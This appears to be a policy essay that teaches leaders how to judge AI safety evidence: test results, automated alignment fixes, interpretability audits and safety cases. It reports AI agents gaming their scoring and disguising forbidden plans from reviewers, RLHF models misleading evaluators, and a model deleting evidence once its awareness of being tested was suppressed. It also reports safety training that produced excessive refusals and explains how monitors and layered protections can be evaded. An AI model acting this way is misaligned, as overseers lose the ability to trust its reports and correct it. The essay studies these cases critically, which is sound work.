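A leader can ask who ran the test and whether the developer could have stopped them from publishing. METR examined Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides informally understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's unflattering findings therefore deserve more weight than a favourable report under the same terms would.

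He should also ask how many versions the developer tested and how many times. It is better to ask the organisation running the test, because it has its own records. LMArena knew how many models Meta had entered, whatever Meta announced. Even an honest answer of "one" may mislead if the developer's staff practised on a copy of the test, so he needs new test questions here as much as in a staged test.

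When a developer publishes a model, as Meta did, outsiders can easily check whether the tested model is the one people will use. When the model stays on the company's servers, an outsider can open an ordinary customer account and repeat part of the test. Testing a version that nobody will be able to buy can also be useful. OpenAI gave METR both the final Sol and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual restrictions. A test of an unrestricted version can show what the model is capable of, but not how often the product will refuse a dangerous request, so a report needs to state which version produced each score.

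The last question is what the score would be under a critic's preferred scoring rule. Scoring rules can matter even when nobody cheats. Shortly after the Llama 4 launch, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, changed its rules to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's index, while Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. A leader can ignore a scoring dispute if both rules give nearly the same result. Otherwise, he needs to decide which rule fits his purpose before anyone acts on the score. For example, a law that restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours would cover Sol under two of METR's three calculations but not under its usual one, so legislators would have to specify in it how to treat cheating.

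## A claimed fix: Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A leader who has seen a worrying test score will want to hear that somebody has fixed the problem, and a study from August 2026 seemed to offer that news. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour and made progress on all of them. The version on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A leader who saw only that title would not learn that the claim is limited to failures researchers already know how to measure.

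### Ten failures and a score

The researchers defined each failure as a specific behaviour:

| Failure | What the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in material the model is processing |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps for an advantage the task does not require |
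| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source provided does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
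| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, they chose three to five benchmarks and a small, freely available model that did badly on them. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, wrote a description of a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could see the other copies' results and build on them, but it could not see the test questions. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used benchmark data or borrowed answers from a stronger model.

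The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. To combine three benchmarks, the researchers multiplied the shares of the gap closed on each and took the cube root, which lowers the score of a method that neglects one benchmark. Shares of 90%, 90% and 1% average about 60%, but this formula gives about 20%.

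The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. A politician can understand these percentages but has to trust that a perfect score on the chosen benchmarks is related to safety.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants earned $150 an hour.

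Anthropic's summary illustrates this with deception, where a chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the 85% is an average over the best methods from several runs. According to the accompanying text, Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The best human proposal therefore closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on whether "20%" means percentage points or a proportion. Someone who glanced at the chart would conclude that the experts had closed little of the gap, when one of them had closed most of it. At their core, the best human proposal and the agents' best method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure.

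Anthropic does not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the humans each wrote a proposal without seeing any results and could not revise it. The research team carried out the proposals. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck helped them, as it does whenever a developer picks the best of many versions. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed the check on the model's general abilities, which is not very surprising for untested plans. A fairer contest would also let the human researchers see a score after each attempt.

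### What a safer model may have lost

The easiest way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, the agents worked on ten safety problems at once. Their highest-scoring version reached 48 points, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version they accepted scored 22. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 refused too much. Without that check, the agents would have delivered a model that scored much higher on safety but was less useful. A leader could spot an extreme case by asking the repaired model for help with a few ordinary tasks.

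In the main study, all ten winning methods also made the model worse at following detailed instructions, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points. They passed anyway, because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse in the model's abilities but cannot confirm that they are unchanged, and write that the methods "largely" preserve them. Anthropic's summary, the document a minister's staff would be most likely to read, omits this caveat and says that Claude improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

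### Fixing only the known cases

A fix can also work on the failures its makers know about and do little for the rest. Suppose that 1,000 kinds of request make a model misbehave, and its developer knows of 200 (all these numbers are invented). Engineers train the model on those 200:

| | Known triggers | Unknown triggers | All triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| After the fix | 2 | 560 | 562 |
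| Reduction | 99% | 30% | 44% |

The engineers can truthfully report that they have removed 99% of known failures. Whoever summarizes that report next may leave out the word "known", and the leader will then think the problem is almost gone when more than half of it remains.

A held-out test, which uses cases that the people or systems being judged have not seen, would expose this. If a separate team had found 50 of the unknown triggers and kept them secret, the repaired model would fail on about 35.

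Chen and colleagues produced a real example when they scored one team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks the agents had not worked on, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. This is why the main study scored agents on several benchmarks at once and held another back. The top method for each of the ten failures did better on the held-out benchmark than the untrained model. The researchers also had an AI auditor, another Claude model, invent new situations and judge the replies in conversations of one, three and five turns. The chosen methods scored better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation.

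These are good results, and much stronger than a score on familiar tests. But the researchers chose held-out benchmarks to test the same mechanism as the originals. For example, the study's deception tests dealt with models that lie because someone pressures them, and a fix for that may not help with models that lie because someone instructs them to. For power seeking, the held-out test consisted of new games from a collection the agents were already working on. A leader can therefore conclude little from a passed held-out test without knowing how different the new cases were and who chose them.

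### Research that a computer cannot mark

In Chen's study, the agents could get an automatic score within the hour showing whether an idea had worked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Claude model on questions with no such score, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether a chatbot's personality can be split into traits that developers can control separately. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The agents had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

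The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. In the alarm project, the agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and concluded that no signal of that kind could. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

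A minister who received the alarm paper would see experiments, references and a definite conclusion. He wouldn't be able to tell from the paper that the conclusion didn't follow, and it took someone who had spent months on the question to point that out.

Chen's agents also had about 150 scored attempts at each failure and needed only to improve on an untrained model, whereas Kirgis's agents had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, but later models may do better.

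Still, the contrast helps in judging claims about AI researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had already reported that agents outperformed humans at alignment research, and Kirgis and colleagues class that project too as one an automatic scorer could mark. An automatic scorer could not mark an answer to "Is this system safe enough to release?" A developer can turn that into a question it could mark by choosing ten benchmarks, but choosing them takes expert judgement, which a leader is less likely to notice there.

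### An AI author as a subordinate

An AI agent can produce a slanted report even without a motive such as an official's desire for promotion. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so if the raters can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, the training rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on models that are now old. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training the models raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the accuracy of the work. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Although nobody had trained them to mislead, the models had learned to back wrong answers with selective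 or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own checks.

The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the figures don't apply to an expert who has a week to examine a current system's work. They are more relevant to a minister who has three minutes to read a one-page summary.

The agents of 2026 sometimes tried to get round their reviewers. Chen and colleagues' monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the training data imitated a test, and in eight, the agent disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported result.

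That low rate counts only the cheating that the monitors found, and the monitors were Claude models too. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal its plans to cheat. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why more reviewing may not solve the problem. Reviewers reject the errors they notice, so if agents keep revising their work until it passes, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing. AI systems that share training data or internal numbers may share blind spots, so approval from five copies of a model is much weaker evidence than approval from five independent people.

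Kirgis and colleagues' two agents were more honest than this might suggest. They dropped attractive claims when experiments went against them, and the researchers found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results in the final papers. But both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of their several AI reviewing tools and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. A leader can guard against that by asking for all the reviews, whether the author is a person or a machine.

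### What a thousand clean trials prove

Sometimes the evidence for a fix is that the failure has not happened again. Suppose a repaired model goes through *n* independent trials without failing once. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out only those rates that would make the result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate still allowed is the one for which:

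(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could therefore be as high as 3 in 1,000. It may well be lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
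| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The benchmarks in Chen's study averaged about 200 questions, so even a perfect score on one would belong in the first row.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. A thousand slight variations on ten scripts may give the leader little more information than ten trials would, and ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%. If the model detects that the trials are tests, the rule can't be used to estimate how often it fails elsewhere. After asking how many trials were run, the leader would therefore learn more by asking how many really different situations they covered.

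### Who can repeat the fix

Other researchers can check much of Chen's main study. Anthropic published the software, and anyone can download the small models, so a university could rerun the agents or try the winning methods on new tests. A government could pay for this without understanding the methods.

The result that matters most to a leader is harder to check. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an audit covering the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet 5 had seen its score on this audit after each of more than 50 attempts, so the 65% is partly due to practice. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not apply directly to alignment as a whole. Only Anthropic can give outsiders the early version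 of Opus 4.8 they would need to repeat the experiment.

To check this kind of fix to a model, the leader could insist that outsiders write the held-out test and that the developer hand over the finished model before seeing the test. The outsiders should test the version that will go on sale, because developers often keep training a model after repairing it, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

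## A finding from inside the model: audits with a planted hidden goal

A held-out test shows how a repaired model behaves, but not why. When Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5 in June 2026, it also made a claim about why the model behaved as it did. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to finish a user's task. Based on its interpretability analyses, Anthropic reported that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them.

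A politician can easily see why this matters, because an employee who knowingly breaks the rules is a different problem from one who blunders. He could also read a transcript of the destructive steps, but it wouldn't show him that the model was aware of what it was doing. That claim is about activations, the thousands of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes each word. An interpretability claim is a claim that some pattern in these numbers represents a concept, such as "this is a test", or an intention, such as misleading the user. Researchers have to infer what a pattern means, often by collecting the passages where it is strongest and giving it a name.

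### A picture with a label

Researchers often find such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks a model's activations into many patterns called features. A person or another AI reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. The leader gets a slide with the label and a few highlighted passages.

Suppose a feature labelled "hiding information from the user" is active while a model summarises a budget. The slide would look the same whether the feature tracks an intention to conceal something or responds to the word "confidential" in the budget.

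A label that scores well on researchers' checks may not be evidence that a model intends to conceal something. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took a family of open language models and replaced the numbers the models had learned with random ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on the scrambled copies. A larger AI labelled a sample of the features, then judged whether highlighted words fitted each label. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the labels for the scrambled networks scored about as well as those for the real ones, even though a scrambled network has learned nothing and so can't intend to conceal anything.

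Its labels can still score well because its features tend to respond to only one or a few words. "The word 'river'" may be an accurate label for such a feature, but it describes the text, not the model's reasoning. In the trained models, features became less tied to single words in the later stages of processing, so the study doesn't show that all labels are meaningless. But a leader can't tell from a high label score whether a feature represents an abstract concept or just detects a word.

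Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the tool instead of the model. Sparse autoencoders with important parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers also tested the tool on artificial data made from 3,200 features they had chosen. In the more realistic version, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7% to 9% of these features, although they reproduced the data fairly well. Results can also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained the tool repeatedly on one model with different random starting values, and only 30% of the features were shared.

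All this gives a subordinate room to slant a result. One of the autoencoders in Korznikov's study had 131,072 features. If one in 10,000 (an invented rate) had an alarming label and was active on a given transcript, a team that wanted to raise a false alarm would have about 13 to choose from. A team could also give false reassurance by reporting that no deception feature was active, without mentioning that its tool may have missed most of the model's features.

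A leader can ask for the same analysis of a scrambled network. If the resulting slides are equally impressive, the original slides are weak evidence. The leader can also ask to see every feature that was active on the passage, not just the three most striking, and have someone who hasn't seen the features' labels write new labels for them.

### Whether evidence from inside a model could persuade anyone

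In April 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that even a sound finding of this kind would probably not move decision-makers. He imagines a tool that honestly reports what an AI's actions will lead to. The tool flags one action as having very bad consequences and being unlikely to be an accident, but people can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this warning would lead anyone to take a costly step such as withdrawing the AI, however well theory and experiments supported the tool. He thinks the evidence for such a step must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

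He makes several exceptions. Work on internals can lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly terrible, though he warns that enough searching might make any model look misaligned. Such work can also help explain an incident, for example by indicating whether an AI that sabotaged research was dangerously misaligned. It might also be enough if researchers could read malign reasoning inside a model and that reasoning predicted what the model did. Internal evidence could also trigger a commitment people had made in advance, perhaps in a binding contract.

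The last exception is probably the most useful to a politician. A minister who would never act on an alarm he doesn't understand might still agree in advance on what will happen if it goes off. But once a launch depends on the alarm, the developer's staff have a reason to adjust the model or the alarm until it stays silent.

One commenter thought Greenblatt was probably right but had offered little more than an intuition, and suggested studying how governments came to act on tobacco and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Another doubted that bad behaviour by AI moves leaders either, since Google's Gemini had told a user to kill himself and little seemed to change. Someone else replied that policy people in Europe do cite that case when arguing for holding AI companies responsible.

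A third commenter compared internal evidence to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has no outward symptoms because such a recording shows patterns that have often preceded illness. Leaders might come to trust an internal alarm in the same way if it had repeatedly coincided with visible misbehaviour. This seems to me the strongest objection, but doctors have the histories of many patients who did fall ill, and AI researchers have no comparable record. Greenblatt accepted a similar point from another reader but expected it to make little difference unless the alarm had been right many times about models in real use.

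Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in an essay published soon afterwards. He argued that because it is hard to see inside models, it is hard to find definitive evidence of deception or power-seeking, and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with them. Some commenters thought the two positions were compatible, because researchers could use what they learn inside a model to find behaviour that anyone can recognise.

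### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it seemed to be in a test. As with the blackmail test, the model may have scored perfectly because it behaves well or because it recognised the test.

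To separate these explanations, the researchers compared the model's activations on pairs of short descriptions. In one pair, the first described an AI undergoing a test and the second an AI talking to a user. The difference in activations was a pattern associated with being tested. The researchers also picked out sparse-autoencoder features that seemed related to tests or fakery. They then suppressed these patterns, one at a time, while the model worked through the scenarios.

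Suppressing any of the patterns made the model remark on tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, though for most patterns the rate was between zero and 5%. In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been secretly sharing its techniques with students, and the model had a chance to delete the evidence before an inspection. Normally it refused. With one of the patterns suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

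A leader can read both transcripts and see the difference, but he has to trust that the researchers suppressed the model's recognition of the test and not something else. They checked one other explanation, that any strong interference makes a model misbehave. When they interfered equally strongly with ten random features, the model did not misbehave at all.

Anthropic could not rule out that the patterns it suppressed mixed recognition of tests with good behaviour, or that suppressing them had made the model reason less well. The researchers had also chosen the strength of suppression that gave the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. In another set of scenarios about financial crime, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero. Even with the most effective suppression, Sonnet 4.5 behaved slightly better than the older Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original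 100 scenarios.

Later work on an open model, QwQ-32B, shows that the worry about mixed patterns is realistic. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons (individual units in the network) whose activity changed most when the model remarked on being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual levels nearly stopped the remarks. It also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even in runs where the model hadn't mentioned a test. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. The drop shrank by about half when the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal.

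The label "test-recognition neurons" would therefore be an overstatement. One of them made the model more likely to write "test", but another made it more likely to write "refuse". A critic who suppressed them and said that the model behaves well only when watched would be partly wrong.

Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always reveal worse behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so did not raise the measured rate of self-preservation in either model tested. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Sonnet 5 model appeared largely able to tell tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The Sonnet 4.5 result is a good reason to distrust a perfect score and ask for a more realistic test. Like the blackmail rates, the 8% or 9% doesn't estimate how often the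 model misbehaves for customers.

### Hiding a goal for auditors to find

A leader can judge an interpretability method without understanding it if someone tests the people who use it. In a planted-flaw test, one group deliberately trains a defect into a model, and auditors who don't know what the defect is use the method to try to find it.

Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The planted goal was to get high scores from the reward model, the software that scores a language model's answers during training, even when that made the answers worse for the user. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it began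 to exploit others that were described only in the documents. Finally, they trained it to conceal its goal.

Four teams then looked for the hidden goal. Three could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger test, also reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing itself.

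Any politician can understand that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. But those three teams had the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Four teams and one model are also too few for a reliable success rate, and nobody can repeat the test with the same people once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperformed, had similar limits. It used ten models and a single team of auditors, so it could not produce a detection rate. Several methods that use a model's internals looked promising, but only when the researchers tried them after the game, knowing which models were underperforming on purpose.

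Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right.

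The table gives some of the results. Its last column is a separate calculation of how far a leader should trust a model in which such an auditor found no flaw, if he began at even odds and the auditor never accused a sound model:

belief that the model is sound = 1 ÷ (2 − hit rate)

| What the auditor could do besides chat | Hit rate | Belief that the model is sound if the auditor finds nothing |
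|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | 61% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% | 56% |
| Have a second AI write many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% | 67% |
| Have the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% | 68% |
| Have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% | 70% |

These hit rates are too low to justify much confidence in an audit that finds nothing. The three best methods also work without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped the agent somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but on average they made it slightly worse with the models given the stronger training against confessing.

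When a tool finds a flaw in a model, a leader should ask whether other methods would also have found it. In one case, the agent used chat alone and discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, which would seem impressive on its own, but having a second AI write openings for the model's answers raised it to 15.

These hit rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a sound model, because every model in the test had a planted flaw and the agent always had to make ten guesses. An auditor who accused every model of every possible flaw would have a perfect hit rate. A leader therefore needs a test that includes some sound models and lets auditors report finding nothing.

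### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a natural flaw may be more spread out. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts that researchers had implanted in models, found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted one, which the training documents had repeatedly described as surprising. A team that wanted a high success rate could plant flaws that are this easy to find.

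Planting can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two published collections of models with planted behaviours. In one, some models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for an explanation got none. In the other, a simple tool for reading a model's internals tended to work better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. So a tool's hit rate may be too high or too low, depending on how researchers planted the flaws.

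For this reason, a study of behaviour that nobody planted is particularly useful. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched models' responses for odd behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its causes. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of random numbers the program would produce. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the program to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. Someone who can't code can understand that result, and an aide could repeat the experiment.

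The researchers then asked AI agents to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internals. All three tools had helped auditors in tests with planted flaws, but none improved these predictions. The result was the same when models from other companies made the predictions.

Three of the four authors work for Anthropic, which has invested heavily in interpretability, and Karvonen led the development of one of the tools. The negative result therefore went against their interests. But its scope is limited. Most of the behaviours were ordinary mistakes and quirks rather than hidden goals, and the agents could only read the models' internals, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 researchers also altered them.

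### Approval without an explanation

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that leaders shouldn't make approval depend on explaining a model's internals. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works. It relies on her training and exams, checks her results, and can withdraw her permission to practise. They propose that an AI system should likewise be approved only for a particular use, and only if there are independent checks, monitoring after release, someone responsible for the system, a way for people it affects to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing it.

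They also cite a clinical study in which a model's internals indicated hazards more reliably than its answers did, by 53 percentage points. A leader who heard only that the model "recognises" dangerous cases could wrongly assume it warns people about them.

Their proposal suits a politician, who can check whether a monitoring plan exists more easily than whether a feature has the right label. But monitoring works best when failures are frequent enough to notice and small enough to survive. It may also not happen in practice. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a plan to study the devices after they went on sale. And a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm could pass both the exam and years of monitoring. Evidence from inside the model might give an earlier warning,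 so it is worth having if the people who produce it can show how often they are right.

A leader could therefore have outsiders plant flaws in several copies of a model, using different training methods, and leave other copies alone. The auditors shouldn't know which copies have flaws, and a second team should try to find the flaws only by chatting with the models. If the auditors do clearly better, their tools are helping. If they later report a hidden goal in a real product, the leader can ask them to write down an input that will make the model act on that goal, and then watch someone else run it.

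## A safety case: the Nimrod aircraft and OpenAI's 2026 proposal

Test scores, fixes and audits each cover a narrow question, so someone still has to use the results to argue for a decision. A safety case is that argument in writing, for one system and one stated use. British law has required safety cases for nuclear plants since 1965, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying. Offshore oil platforms followed in 1992, after explosions and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

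In a safety case, the operator has to show how it controls the dangers. Under the older approach, the operator only had to obey rules that officials had written after earlier accidents. The newer approach suits AI because nobody yet knows what a complete set of rules would contain.

### Building a short safety case

The author starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. The author should also state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims. Suppose a tax office wants to show that an AI agent is acceptably safe to repair its software for the next six months (all the numbers are invented):

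| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts something harmful in at most 1 task in 1,000 | It made no such attempt in 3,000 test tasks | It behaves at work as it does in tests |
| If it does, the sealed network stops it 99 times in 100 | Hired hackers got out in 1 of 100 attempts | The agent is no better at hacking than they are |
| If it gets out, a monitor stops it 95 times in 100 | The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attacks | Real attacks look like the staged ones |

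The agent does damage only if all three protections fail, so the author multiplies:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 5/100 = 1 harmful task in 2,000,000

A minister can follow this and will probably find it reassuring. But the multiplication also depends on a fourth assumption, missing from the table, that the protections fail independently. An agent that waited until it had found both a way out and a way past the monitor would succeed every time it tried. The risk could then be as high as 1 in 1,000, 2,000 times greater, even though all the evidence in the table would still be correct.

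The leader can see what the author claims, for which use, and whether the author gives evidence for each claim. He has to trust that the evidence is genuine and that the author has thought of every important way the system could fail. The second is harder to check, because nothing in the document shows that a danger was overlooked.

### Three signatures on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The pipe dated from about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989, so the danger had existed for years.

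*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident (executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The Nimrod did have a safety case. It took almost four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

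BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained.

The customer, a project team in the Ministry of Defence, had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting and later signed too, without reading any of the reports. The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

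| | What they could have seen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Its own list of unfinished hazards | It concealed how many there were |
| QinetiQ | BAE's reports | It signed without reading them |
| Ministry project team | BAE's reports and the air force's experience | It accepted the work, then misjudged H73 |
| Crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base | How the aircraft behaved in daily use | They had no part in the safety case |

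In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that very few people at the base knew the safety case existed. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

A minister who asked about the Nimrod in 2005 could truthfully have been told that the manufacturer had assessed it, an independent adviser had signed and the ministry's own team had accepted the result. Three signatures give more protection when each person has checked the work independently. If three people each have an even chance of noticing a flaw and work independently, all of them will miss it only one time in eight, but if two of them sign without reading, the flaw gets through half the time. A leader can find out whether the signatories checked the work by asking each of them what they read and what they made the author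 change.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but even if the fleet had made 30,000 flights without this kind of fire (an invented figure), the true rate could still have been one in 10,000. The record also came partly from younger aircraft in easier conditions. By 2005 the Nimrods were old, the ministry kept postponing their retirement, and the air force was using them heavily over Afghanistan and Iraq. Somebody could make the same mistake by arguing that an AI model is safe to control a government network because millions of people have used it as a chatbot without disaster.

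In 1998 an internal review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people for its work. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, the team's concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting on its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A further warning came in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

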